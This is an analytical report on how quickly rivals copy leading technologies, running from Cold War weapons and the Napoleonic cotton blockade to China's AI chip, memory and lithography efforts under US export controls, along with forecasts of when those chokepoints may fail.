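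The Diplomat's *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US* (2019) points out that, if the brothers are right, the first mover's advantage in weapons may be growing, contrary to what scholars had long believed.

However, two cases are too few to establish a trend. Germany in 1900 and China in 2000 differed not only in the complexity of the weapons they were copying but also in other ways, including how far behind they started. The hydrogen bomb is a counterexample, since it was more complicated than the atomic bomb but the Soviet Union matched it sooner.

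The brothers also measure whether a rival can match the performance of the best weapon. This is closer to parity than to a first copy, so a Chinese stealth fighter that flies but performs worse does not refute their argument. They were judging an attempt still under way, and an observer in 1948 could have written a similar account of the Soviet atomic bomb, which was first tested in 1949.

Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the article in the same journal within a year, and the brothers replied (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues 2019, *Correspondence*).

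### Napoleon's blockade and French cotton

None of these studies can show whether cutting a country off makes it develop its own industry faster. An embargo usually covers a whole country at once, so nobody can observe how that country would have done without one. Juhász (2018, *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*) found a case where parts of the same country lost access to a foreign product to different degrees.

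The product was cotton yarn. In the mid-eighteenth century Britain and France had small cotton industries of similar size. British inventors then mechanised spinning, and by 1790 Britain had about 18,000 jennies, an early spinning machine, while France had 900. When the blockade began, French machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as British yarn did in London.

Late in 1806 Napoleon banned British goods from the European continent. He could close the French coast but not stop smuggling elsewhere. British traders who had shipped directly across the Channel now had to send goods through distant ports such as Gibraltar, Malta and Gothenburg in Sweden. After Spain rose against French rule in 1808, goods also came over the Pyrenees. British yarn therefore became much harder to get in northern France, while supply routes to the south changed far less.

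In a 2015 version of the paper, Juhász reconstructed these routes from ship movements in *Lloyd's List*, a shipping newspaper, and worked out the shortest available route from London to each French department, or administrative district. A kilometre by sea counted as 0.15 kilometres by land, because sea transport was cheaper. The average effective distance to London rose from 379 kilometres to 1,055. She then compared the number of spindles, the part of the machine that twists the thread, in 88 departments in 1803 and 1812, using this equation:

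spindles per 1,000 people = department effect + year effect + γ × ln(effective distance to London)

The department effect absorbs anything that stayed the same in a place, such as its rivers, and the year effect absorbs anything that changed equally everywhere, such as a general rise in demand. γ then measures whether departments that became more isolated from Britain added more spindles than the others. Juhász estimated it at about 33. If one department's effective distance tripled while another's doubled, the first would gain about 13 more spindles per 1,000 people than the second, because 33 × ln(3/2) is about 13.

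Total cotton-spinning capacity in the French Empire rose from about 380,000 spindles to 1.4 million, with the largest growth along the Channel. Wool spinning and leather tanning, which traded less with Britain and had no new machines, did not follow this pattern. Favourable treatment by the state does not explain the growth, because Napoleon disliked cotton, which France had to import raw. He put high tariffs on it and offered a million francs for a machine that could spin flax instead.

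The industry also outlasted the blockade. Each extra spindle that protection had brought to a department by 1812 was associated with two or three more in 1840 and five or six more in 1887. France went from being a net importer of cotton goods before the wars to a net exporter by the end of the blockade. By 1828 cotton goods made up 7.5 percent of its exports.

Juhász's study of the Napoleonic blockade is the best evidence that denying a country a product can speed up its own industry. The blockade kept British yarn out of France, but Britain also banned exports of spinning machines and the emigration of skilled workers until 1843. That ban applied to all of France, so comparing French regions cannot show its effect. Juhász thinks it slowed the French down, because they could get blueprints and hire some British engineers but lacked wide access to tacit knowledge. The economic history blogger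 pseudoerasmus, in *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument* (2016), suspects that too much got past the ban for it to matter.

Her result therefore supports the claim that keeping out a finished product gives local makers customers, but not the claim that withholding the machines helps them too. Today's controls on China cover both chips and chipmaking tools.

Comparing regions also cannot measure the effect on France as a whole. Some modern spinning firms near the Spanish border went bankrupt while the north boomed, so part of the north's gain may have come at the south's expense.

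France did not reach parity with Britain either. Pseudoerasmus notes that French mills had fewer spindles per worker, a crude measure of productivity, and that in 1860 the industry was still not competing with Britain's as Japanese carmakers later did with American ones. *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2024) uses archival records of individual French mills to describe the "trial and error" as owners reorganised production around the new machines.

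Juhász warned against using her findings to justify protection today. She said that multinational firms now move technology and people much more easily, so countries may reach the technological frontier faster by staying open (Smith 2018, *Testing the infant-industry argument*). Her objection is weaker for a country that other governments have cut off, because those firms cannot legally bring it the technology it most needs.

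### Simple products and complex systems

The studies of commercial products and the study of weapons measure different things, which may be why they seem to reach opposite conclusions. Agarwal and Gort count the years until a competitor starts selling, even if its product is worse. Gilli and Gilli examine whether a rival can match the leader's best weapons. Competitors could enter a market sooner but take longer to match the leader, much as Soviet engineers quickly built a first computer and then fell behind.

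Mansfield's study is a fairer test of the contrast because it applied one method to every product. Drugs can be quick to copy without a patent, since an imitator can often work out what a drug contains and start making it. Products that depend on the inventor's accumulated know-how sometimes cost as much to copy as to invent. Seeing the finished product helps an imitator much more with drugs than with these products. But Mansfield did not rank the products by complexity, and none was as complicated as a stealth fighter or an EUV machine.

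Early cotton-spinning machines were among the simple products. The original spinning jenny cost about seven times a spinner's weekly wage, and French mechanics could build one from plans. A blockade may not speed up the copying of a machine with 100,000 parts as much as it did the copying of spinning machines.

Rivals probably copy simple products faster now than they did a century ago, but complex systems probably have not become easier to match and may have become harder. The evidence for faster copying is a sample of 46 products. The evidence on complex systems comes mainly from two weapons and from cases such as lithography.

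### What the samples leave out

Leaving failed copiers out of a list of cases can distort the average considerably. Suppose ten countries try to copy a machine. Five succeed, after 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 years, two give up, and three are still trying after ten years. The successful countries took six years on average, but only three of the ten had succeeded by then, and it took eight years for half of the ten to succeed.

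Monopolies that few rivals tried to break, such as ASML's in EUV, make copying look slower instead.

The larger studies share some of these gaps:

| Study | What it leaves out | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Mansfield, 48 products | Copiers that gave up | Copying looks easier |
| Mansfield, products copied within four years | Unsuccessful products, which few would want to copy | Copying looks more common |
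| Agarwal and Gort | Any product that no competitor ever entered | Monopolies look shorter |
| Gilli and Gilli | Other weapons; China's progress after 2019 | Copying may look harder |
| Juhász | Countries without France's skills and industry | Denial may look more helpful |

Mansfield and his colleagues partly dealt with the first problem. Nobody had yet copied 14 of their 48 products, and instead of dropping these, they asked the inventors to estimate what copying them would take. However, inventors may overestimate how hard their products are to copy, as General Groves did with the atomic bomb.

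Only Juhász's sample includes many places that never adopted the technology. Of her 88 departments, 28 had no mechanised spinning in either 1803 or 1812. Yet all 28 belonged to an empire where at least three mechanics had been building roller-spinning machines before 1785, two decades before the blockade.

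## China's chip industry under export controls, 2019 to 2026

Since 2019, China's chip industry has been losing access in steps to the products it is trying to copy, unlike most of the copiers that economists have timed. The United States and its allies now refuse to sell it the best AI chips, the memory those chips need, and many of the machines that make both. China still makes more than a million AI chips a year, partly from foreign components that its firms stockpiled or smuggled in.

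### The controls

| Date | What the United States and its allies cut off |
|---|---|
| 2019 | EUV machines, and American technology for Huawei |
| 2020 | Chips that TSMC and other foreign foundries made for Huawei with American tools |
| October 2022 | Advanced AI chips, and tools for making advanced chips |
| October 2023 | Versions of those chips adapted to the first rule, and more tools |
| December 2024 | HBM, and 24 more types of chipmaking tool |
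| November 2026 | Large-scale use of advanced chips in data centres abroad |

Allied governments often acted later than Washington. Chinese firms used the delay to stockpile chips, chemicals and DUV lithography machines, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*.

The rule of October 2022 defined an advanced chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, explain the measure:

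TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The US export rule restricted chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, about 30 percent of the H100's, but only if they could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia reduced the data rate and kept selling nearly the same chips to China. The Commerce Department banned those versions a year later, and Nvidia designed a much weaker chip, the H20.

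The American government has also loosened its controls. It restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 but was allowing them again by August, reportedly in return for looser Chinese controls on critical minerals. On 8 December 2025 it announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, with the government taking 25 percent of the proceeds.

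Few of Nvidia's H200 chips reached China. In July 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described a growing list of licensed buyers but negligible deliveries. Beijing also held sales back by issuing its own import licences case by case. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), American licences were thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside the Chinese mainland. In late August, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026) reported that Nvidia still expected no data-centre revenue from the country.

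Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in its third quarter, then stopped, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the company announced the end of sales on 17 November, a week after chief executive Jensen Huang, who had negotiated the arrangement with President Trump, left.

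The sales were much smaller than critics had feared. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, McGuire warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Even at $20,000 each, half of what Epoch AI assumes for Nvidia's B300, $2.4 billion would buy only 120,000 H200s, or 4 percent of the three million.

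Chinese companies could still legally rent Nvidia chips in other countries. On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to supply chips to any data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H100s. Data centres already providing more have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials see a risk that buyers will pass them on to China. BIS (2026), the department's export control office, said the aim was to stop companies from using remote access to get around limits on physical shipments.

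### Huawei's AI chips

Huawei's flagship chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's H100. It comes in two versions, probably because Huawei has too little high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to put in every chip. A chatbot's chips first process the question, which takes mostly arithmetic, and then write the answer piece by piece, which takes mostly fast access to memory. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR, the version for the first stage, uses a slower memory that Chinese firms can make in quantity. The 950DT, the version for the second stage, uses the scarce HBM and moves data 2.5 times as fast as the 950PR. Huawei planned to release the 950DT in the last quarter of 2026.

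By the American government's measure, the 950 is weaker than the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025. McGuire takes this as a sign that Huawei struggles to make powerful chips at Chinese factories. The 910C's specifications were close to the H100's, but researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that it performed about 60 percent as well in use.

Software accounts for some of that shortfall. Leading AI companies have used Nvidia's programming tools, CUDA, for years, while Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia chips.

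Huawei tries to compensate for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips, while Huawei already links 384 and plans to link 8,192. Epoch AI considers this the area where Huawei is most competitive. But every chip in Nvidia's system can reach every other at full speed, whereas distant chips in Huawei's largest system have to share slower connections. The effect on performance depends on the task, and Huawei has not published the figures needed to measure it.

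### SMIC's factories

SMIC, which makes most of the Ascend 950's processors, fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC does with the process for Nvidia's next chips. SMIC has no EUV machines and relies on multipatterning with DUV. Its next process should be only about 20 percent denser. SMIC's current process belongs to the 7-nanometre class, and McGuire notes that the last Nvidia chip made with a 7-nanometre process came out in 2020.

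SMIC quickly replaced TSMC as the chipmaker for some of Huawei's products. Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020, and in 2023 it released the Mate 60, a phone with a 7-nanometre chip from SMIC. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* counts 33 Chinese components and five foreign ones in a later Huawei phone. But SMIC made these chips on imported machines, so the three years show how long SMIC took to learn to use foreign tools well, which is much easier than making them.

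It is less clear how many AI chips SMIC has made. Huawei got around the ban by ordering wafers from TSMC through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company. CSIS reports that TSMC made about 2 million processor dies (pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) before it discovered the fraud, and McGuire says nearly 3 million.

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 Huawei had used its stockpiled memory in roughly 300,000 of its 910B chips, which have one die each, and 610,000 of its 910Cs, which have two, for a total of about 1.5 million dies. Another 430,000 910Cs in 2026 would bring the total to about 2.4 million. TSMC could have made nearly all of these dies if McGuire's figure is right, and most of them if CSIS's is. If it did, the Ascend 950 is Huawei's first flagship in years to depend mainly on Chinese factories, and it is a better guide than the 910C to what those factories can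 do.

Huawei's long-term answer to SMIC's limits is to stack one layer of circuits on top of another, a method it calls LogicFolding. Huawei says its 2026 phone chip, the first to use the method, has 54 percent more transistors per unit area than the previous one. AI chips are much harder to stack because they are much larger, and so more likely to contain a defect. If 70 percent of 137-square-millimetre phone chips worked, only about 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre AI chips would work at the same defect rate. A stack needs two good layers, so about half of the phone stacks would succeed (0.7 × 0.7) but only 1 to 2 percent of the AI stacks (0.12 × 0.12). Testing the layers before joining them would reduce the waste.

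Chinese firms are relatively strong in packaging because foreign chip companies have sent them that work for decades. Export controls also do not cover most of the tools for bonding layers together.

### Memory, stockpiles and smuggling

The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how many AI chips Huawei can make. Chinese HBM is two generations behind the best, and little of it is produced. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was using about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and analysts expected 30,000 by the end of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia could have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei could get from Chinese suppliers.

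Epoch AI arrives at its estimate of 1.5 million Huawei chips in 2026 by adding up the memory available from each source:

| Source of memory | Chip | Number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 |
| Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 |

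About a third of the chips therefore use foreign memory, and only 16 percent use Chinese HBM.

Chinese firms expected a ban on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and stockpiled about 13 million 16-gigabyte stacks in the last months of 2024, or 208 million gigabytes. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of this, about 166 million gigabytes. The chips Huawei built from late 2024 to the end of 2025 would have used about 122 million, allowing for a fifth lost in packaging. The remaining 45 million would be enough for about 280,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, after the same losses. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 chips because smuggled HBM was probably used instead of some of the stockpile in 2025. It expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

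Epoch AI's figures for smuggling are much less certain, and it calls the estimate "highly speculative". It took the monthly revenues of two Samsung distributors that allegedly smuggle HBM to China, treated unusual increases as smuggling revenue, and divided by an assumed price of $15 a gigabyte. This method would count a legitimate rise in sales as smuggling and miss any other smugglers.

People also smuggle finished chips. In one case that CSIS describes, three men set up a company called Luxuriate Your Life, which bought $390 million worth of servers containing banned Nvidia chips. The servers went on to Malaysia, and Singapore charged the men with deceiving the sellers. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites journalists' estimates that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China during the second Trump administration by 2025.

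CSIS thinks controls on machines can work better than controls on chips. Chips are small and firms make millions of them, while chipmaking machines are heavy, few, and hard to install and maintain. Huawei's experience fits this. It obtained TSMC's dies and Samsung's memory despite the controls, but its manufacturer still has no EUV machine.

### Chipmaking machines

Chinese firms supplied 35 percent of the equipment that the country's fabs bought in 2025, up from about 10 percent three years earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Their share was above 40 percent in etching and thin-film deposition, 25 percent in measurement and 18 percent in lithography, where most of their machines were for older chips or packaging. Since the end of 2025, fabs have had to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers, which guarantees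 local toolmakers customers even for inferior machines.

In July 2026, news reports said a state-owned Shanghai company, Aishengna, had begun making immersion DUV machines, the most advanced kind of DUV. It planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML installs about 130 in a typical year. SMIC, CXMT and another chipmaker, Hua Hong, were to receive Aishengna's first machines for testing. Aishengna has not confirmed the reports or published the speed or accuracy of its machines, and it still imports many critical parts from Japan.

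SMIC had been testing an earlier version of the machine since September 2025. The *Financial Times* compared it to an ASML model from 2008, which would put the time to a first copy at about 17 years. But the company that built it was founded in 2022, so its own effort took about three years. Neither figure is final, because no factory is known to use the machine for production. SMEE, another Chinese firm, announced an immersion machine in 2023, but no fab has used it.

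For now, Chinese fabs depend on the ASML machines they already have. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress that had not become law as of August 2026, would bar companies from selling immersion machines to China's main chipmakers and from servicing those already installed. This would threaten all of China's advanced chip production. Chinese fabs have prepared by using outside engineers and parts from unofficial dealers.

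China is much further behind in EUV. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. It produced EUV light but had not printed a chip. More than 3,000 researchers work on the programme, which Huawei coordinates. The Soviet atomic project had far more workers, but most of them were miners and builders, so the two counts are not directly comparable.

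In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt EUV light source (Li 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). The company said that 90 percent of the light source's parts came from China. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts by a different method, while ASML's machines use about 600 watts.

ASML's history gives a rough idea of how far behind these sources are. Its source started at one watt in 2010 and doubled in power about once a year. At that rate, ASML passed 15 watts around 2014 and 100 watts around 2017, which puts Langdao Silex about 12 years behind and the Harbin group nearly ten. Comparing power alone may understate the gap, because by 2010 ASML already had its one-watt source inside a complete prototype at Samsung, and it still took nine more years for chips made with EUV to go on sale.

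Jo quotes Korean specialists who suspect political motives for the Chinese announcements. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV researcher at Hanyang University, thinks China may want to persuade the United States that controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University says state-funded projects are under pressure to show results. Ahn also says a Korean company has printed a pattern with its own EUV source, which has little significance for commercial chipmaking. South Korea competes with China in chips, so its experts have a stake in the question, but they are right to distinguish a light source from a working machine.

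### Four years behind, with a 26th of the output

The table puts Epoch AI's measures of Huawei's distance from Nvidia in 2026 side by side.

| Measure, 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best chip's memory bandwidth, terabytes a second | 4 | 8 | 2× |
| AI chips made | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9× |
| Best chip's 4-bit arithmetic, quadrillion operations a second | 2 | 13.5 | 6.8× |
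| Total computing power made, H100-equivalents | 0.88 million | 23 million | 26× |

The last figure combines the number of chips with their computing power. The average Huawei chip has 0.59 times the computing power of an H100 and the average Nvidia chip has 3.9 times, so Nvidia's chips are 6.6 times as powerful on average. Nvidia also makes 3.9 times as many chips as Huawei, which gives its output about 26 times the total computing power (6.6 × 3.9).

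Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei is about four years behind in both chip performance and total output. The same lag produces a larger ratio in quantities that double faster. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit arithmetic performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled every 1.43 years, and their memory bandwidth about every 3.4 years. A four-year lag therefore implies a ratio of 2^(4/1.43), or about 7, in arithmetic performance and 2^(4/3.4), or about 2.3, in bandwidth. Both are close to the actual ratios. Nvidia's total output is 26 times Huawei's, so a four-year lag implies that Nvidia's output doubled about every ten months, as its chips became both more powerful and more numerous.

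The 26-fold lead also depends on counting chips with foreign parts as Huawei's own output. The next table removes those chips in stages, assuming that CXMT or another Chinese firm makes the 950PR's memory and that each Ascend 950 counts as half an H100.

| Huawei chips that count | H100-equivalents, 2026 | Nvidia's lead |
|---|---|---|
| All | 880,000 | 26× |
| Those with Chinese memory of any kind | about 500,000 | about 46× |
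| Those with Chinese HBM | about 120,000 | about 190× |

The first row shows how much computing power Huawei can supply this year. The other rows are better guides to what Chinese industry could do if the stockpile ran out and smuggling stopped, which is the closest match to China making a first copy on its own. Those rows will also change the fastest, as CXMT makes more HBM.

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80 percent of the AI computing power China makes. On that assumption, China's total would be about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and Nvidia's output would be 21 times as large. This comparison excludes other American designers and includes the chips Nvidia sells around the world.

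### Have the controls lengthened the lead?

Analysts disagree about how the controls have affected the American lead and how long that lead will last. Much of the disagreement arises because they use different measures and time horizons.

| Analysis | What it measures | How far ahead it looks | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire (CFR) | Power of the best chip; total computing power made | 2027 | Wide and growing lead |
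| Epoch AI | The same, plus memory supply | 2030 | Huawei stays three to four years behind |
| CSIS | Whether Chinese products are good enough to sell | Long term, no date | Controls only delay China briefly |
| *Hard Then, Harder Now* | Whether China gets and uses the technology it needs | Decades | Controls weaken over time |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Best chip sold in America against best chip Nvidia may export | No date | Gap unlikely to last long |

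In December 2025, McGuire compared Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans and expected Nvidia's best chip to go from five times as powerful as Huawei's to 17 times by the second half of 2027. Even if Huawei made 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, their total computing power would fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Epoch AI later estimated just under 4 percent for 2026. McGuire concluded that the controls are working and that the US government should keep them.

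Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell of CSIS call the controls "at best a short-term palliative". They expect Chinese firms to find workarounds, sell products that are "nearly as good", and use the revenue to pay for further research. Their main example is Huawei, which seemed to be in irreversible decline after 2019 but recovered within about five years. They also cite memory chips, where China's share of the world market rose from almost nothing to 5 percent in five years.

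These arguments are compatible for the next few years, because a company can fall further behind the best chip and still sell many adequate ones, especially to customers who cannot legally buy anything better. They conflict over whether adequate chips are enough for AI. McGuire thinks they are not, because the computing power used to train the leading models has been doubling about every six months, and DeepSeek has repeatedly called its access to computing power its biggest constraint. CSIS cites DeepSeek as evidence for the opposite view, because its R1 model of January 2025 roughly matched the leading American models. But Del Sozzo and colleagues note that DeepSeek reportedly used a few thousand of Nvidia's H800 chips, the version adapted to the first American rule. R1 is therefore good evidence that clever methods can save computing power, but little evidence of whether China can make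 the chips.

CSIS's other examples are laboratory results, including a transistor from Peking University that reportedly runs 40 percent faster than TSMC's 3-nanometre devices. Such results can matter eventually, but EUV lithography took 33 years to go from first experiments to a machine suited to high-volume production.

The standard in *Hard Then, Harder Now* is instead whether a rival can build what its armed forces need. The Soviet Union trailed in computers for decades but was still a dangerous military power. The paper argues that controls leak more as they expand, as CoCom's did. One of its examples of how well China absorbs foreign technology is solar panels, and China now has 80 percent of world solar cell exports. But China built that industry with foreign expertise and venture capital. Like Samsung's success in memory chips, this shows what a capable latecomer can do with access,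 and is weaker evidence of what one can do without it.

Del Sozzo and colleagues compare the best chip Nvidia could sell to China with the best chip on the American market, by total processing performance (TPP). When the H20 was the best Nvidia could sell to China, the best American chip was 23.6 times as powerful. Approval of the H200 cut the gap to 3.54 times. Nvidia has since stopped those sales, but the gap has not returned to 23.6 because Chinese buyers also have Huawei's chips. The strongest of these by TPP, the Ascend 910C, was about a fifth as powerful as the best American chip when McGuire compared them. China now has chips above the first American limit, a TPP of 4,800, since even the weaker Ascend 950 has a TPP of 8,000. The first limits now only keep China from having more and better chips.

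Those who doubt that China will stay behind in chipmaking point to historical cases, chiefly Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery, which did not stop other countries from mechanising. But the ban may still have slowed them. French cotton mills had not caught up with British ones by 1860.

The same study compares Nvidia with AMD, another American designer, which helps in judging what Huawei might have done without the controls. In 2017 Nvidia's best data-centre chip was about five times as fast as AMD's in 16-bit arithmetic, but by 2025 AMD's was slightly faster. AMD could use TSMC's factories and foreign HBM throughout, whereas Huawei could not legally do so, and its best chip is still far behind. AMD and Huawei differ in other ways, and AMD still trails Nvidia in software and sales, but the comparison suggests that the controls account for a good part of Huawei's lag.

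There is weaker evidence that the controls have also sped up Chinese toolmaking. The local share of equipment purchases more than tripled in three years, though some of that growth would probably have happened anyway, because Beijing had been trying to build its own chip industry before the controls began. Beijing also restricts imports. McGuire thought its refusal to let in the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic, but eight months later it was still limiting how many H200s could enter the mainland. Those limits look more like protection for Chinese chipmakers, and are closer to Napoleon's ban on British yarn than to an American export control.

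Export controls do not cover the Dutch company Besi's machines for bonding layers of silicon, and many Chinese firms still buy them. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the last quarter. Chinese firms are also developing their own bonding machines. Naura, the country's largest toolmaker, showed one in March 2026, but it has to win customers from Besi. Aishengna has much less competition for the customers that ASML cannot serve.

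## Forecasts of how long the AI chip chokepoints will hold

A forecast of when China will make its own advanced AI chips depends largely on which past monopoly the forecaster thinks the current one resembles. The table compares nine cases, and both times start from the leader's first working example.

| Technology, leader and rival | First-copy time | Parity time | Could the rival buy what it needed? | Target |
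|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb: US, Soviet Union | 4 years | about 35 years, in warheads | No, but spies supplied a design | Fixed |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb: US, Soviet Union | 3 years | counted with atomic bombs | No | Fixed |
| Mainframes: IBM, Soviet Union | 7 to 8 years | never | Partly | Moving |
| Microprocessors: US, Soviet Union | 3 to 7 years | never | Partly | Moving |
| Memory chips: US, Japan | under 9 years | 9 years | Yes | Moving |
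| Memory chips (64K on): Japan, Samsung | 4 years | 13 years | Yes | Moving |
| Steppers: GCA, Nikon | under 1 year | 7 years | Yes | Moving |
| EUV lithography: ASML, Nikon | 1 year, for a demonstration machine | never | Mostly | Moving |
| 7-nanometre chips: TSMC, SMIC | 5 years | not yet | DUV machines yes, EUV no | Moving |

Every rival in the table made its first copy within nine years, though the table leaves out countries that gave up. Fewer reached parity. Japan, Samsung and Nikon did so while the technology was still improving, and all three could buy most of what they needed. The Soviet Union reached parity in the number of warheads without that access, but by then it was adding to its stock of a weapon it already knew how to make. No rival under an embargo has reached parity in a technology that was still improving, but only the Soviet Union and China have tried, and two cases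 are too few to show that it is impossible.

### Which past case fits which layer

Huawei's chip designs most resemble the Soviet copies of IBM mainframes. In both cases, the rival was chasing a company that had set the software standard and kept releasing better products, and it stayed a roughly constant number of years behind. Unlike Soviet planners, who had few demanding customers, Huawei has many. Epoch AI thinks Chinese AI companies could find faults in Huawei's software and help fix them, as American ones did for Nvidia.

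Samsung is the natural comparison in memory, because every maker knows roughly what the next generation of chip will be. Samsung took the lead nine years after deciding to enter the business. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, started in 2016, and ten years later its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is still two generations behind. Export controls on the kind of foreign tools that Samsung bought freely are one reason to expect slower progress from CXMT.

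SMIC learned to make 7-nanometre chips on imported machines, as Samsung did with memory chips. But it now has to work around missing equipment, as Soviet engineers did when they split a processor among several simpler chips.

Lithography is the most disputed chokepoint. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) repeats the common description of China's EUV effort as the country's "Manhattan Project". The effort produced a prototype about four years after Huawei took a central role in 2021, which is as long as the Soviet bomb took. However, the prototype has not yet printed a chip. Nikon is a less favorable comparison, because it built a demonstration EUV machine within a year of ASML but never sold a commercial one.

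### Adding ASML's years to China's dates

Low and colleagues published their lithography forecast in June 2026 for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Using ASML as their only reference case, they forecast when Chinese factories would reach large-scale commercial production of 7-nanometre chips on Chinese DUV machines and of 5-nanometre chips on Chinese EUV machines.

They worked out each date in two ways. One starts from when China's industry began:

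Chinese production = year China began + (year of commercial production elsewhere − year the world industry began)

The other starts from China's best current machine:

Chinese production = year of China's machine + (year of commercial production elsewhere − year ASML had a similar machine)

The table gives the earliest and latest date from each method. SMEE and Yuliangsheng are Chinese lithography companies, and krypton fluoride (KrF) machines were the first type of DUV machine.

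| Milestone | China's starting point | Years needed elsewhere | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV for 7 nm, from the start of the industry | 2002, SMEE founded | 1988 to 2018: 30 | 2032 |
| | 2011, SMEE's first KrF machine | 1991 to 2018: 27 | 2038 |
| DUV for 7 nm, from the current machine | 2025, Yuliangsheng's prototype | 2007 to 2015: 8 | 2033 |
| | 2025, Yuliangsheng's prototype | 2007 to 2018: 11 | 2036 |
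| EUV for 5 nm, from the start of the industry | 2015, the Made in China 2025 plan | 1997 to 2020: 23 | 2038 |
| | 2021, Huawei takes a central role | 1997 to 2020: 23 | 2044 |
| EUV for 5 nm, from the current machine | 2025, the Shenzhen prototype | 2008 to 2020: 12 | 2037 |
| | 2025, the Shenzhen prototype | 2006 to 2020: 14 | 2039 |

The DUV dates run from 2032 to 2038 and the EUV dates from 2037 to 2044. Low and colleagues take the midpoint of each range as their median, which gives about 2035 for DUV by both methods, and 2041 or 2038 for EUV, depending on the method. They argue that forecasting either milestone for the 2020s requires strong evidence.

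The sums are simple, so the result depends on the dates used. Counting from SMEE's founding may make China's progress look too easy, because SMEE started almost from nothing, whereas ASML grew out of an existing project at Philips. The 2033 date also uses a looser standard than the rest, because it counts to 2015, when ASML shipped a machine that could make 7-nanometre chips. TSMC did not make them commercially until 2018.

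A month after the forecast, the Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reported that Aishengna, a state-owned company that took in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE, had begun producing immersion DUV machines. Yuliangsheng had been aiming for mass production in 2027, so the report put China about a year ahead of that plan. Low and colleagues had expected the 2027 machine to resemble one that ASML first shipped in 2009. If Aishengna's machine already matches that ASML model, the same method gives 2032 to 2035 (2026 plus six or nine years), only about a year earlier than their forecast.

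Even that may be generous. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) describes the first five machines as 28-nanometre tools that had only just entered validation, when a factory checks whether it can rely on them. JP Morgan analysts pointed out that volume production depends on "yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs". Overlay is how precisely each layer of a chip lines up with the one below, and multipatterning is especially sensitive to it.

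### Reasons for an earlier or later date

Low and colleagues treat their dates as a starting point and list reasons to adjust them, but they do not say how many years each reason should shift the dates.

The best reason to expect an earlier date is that China already knows which method of making EUV light works. ASML had to choose among several, and researchers have since published decades of work on the one it chose. China can also hire people who worked on it. Sources inside the Shenzhen project told Reuters that the prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without former ASML employees. In a 2021 survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), seven chip experts rated skilled people as the most important thing China lacked for making chip equipment, giving them about as much weight as investment, blueprints and machines to inspect combined.

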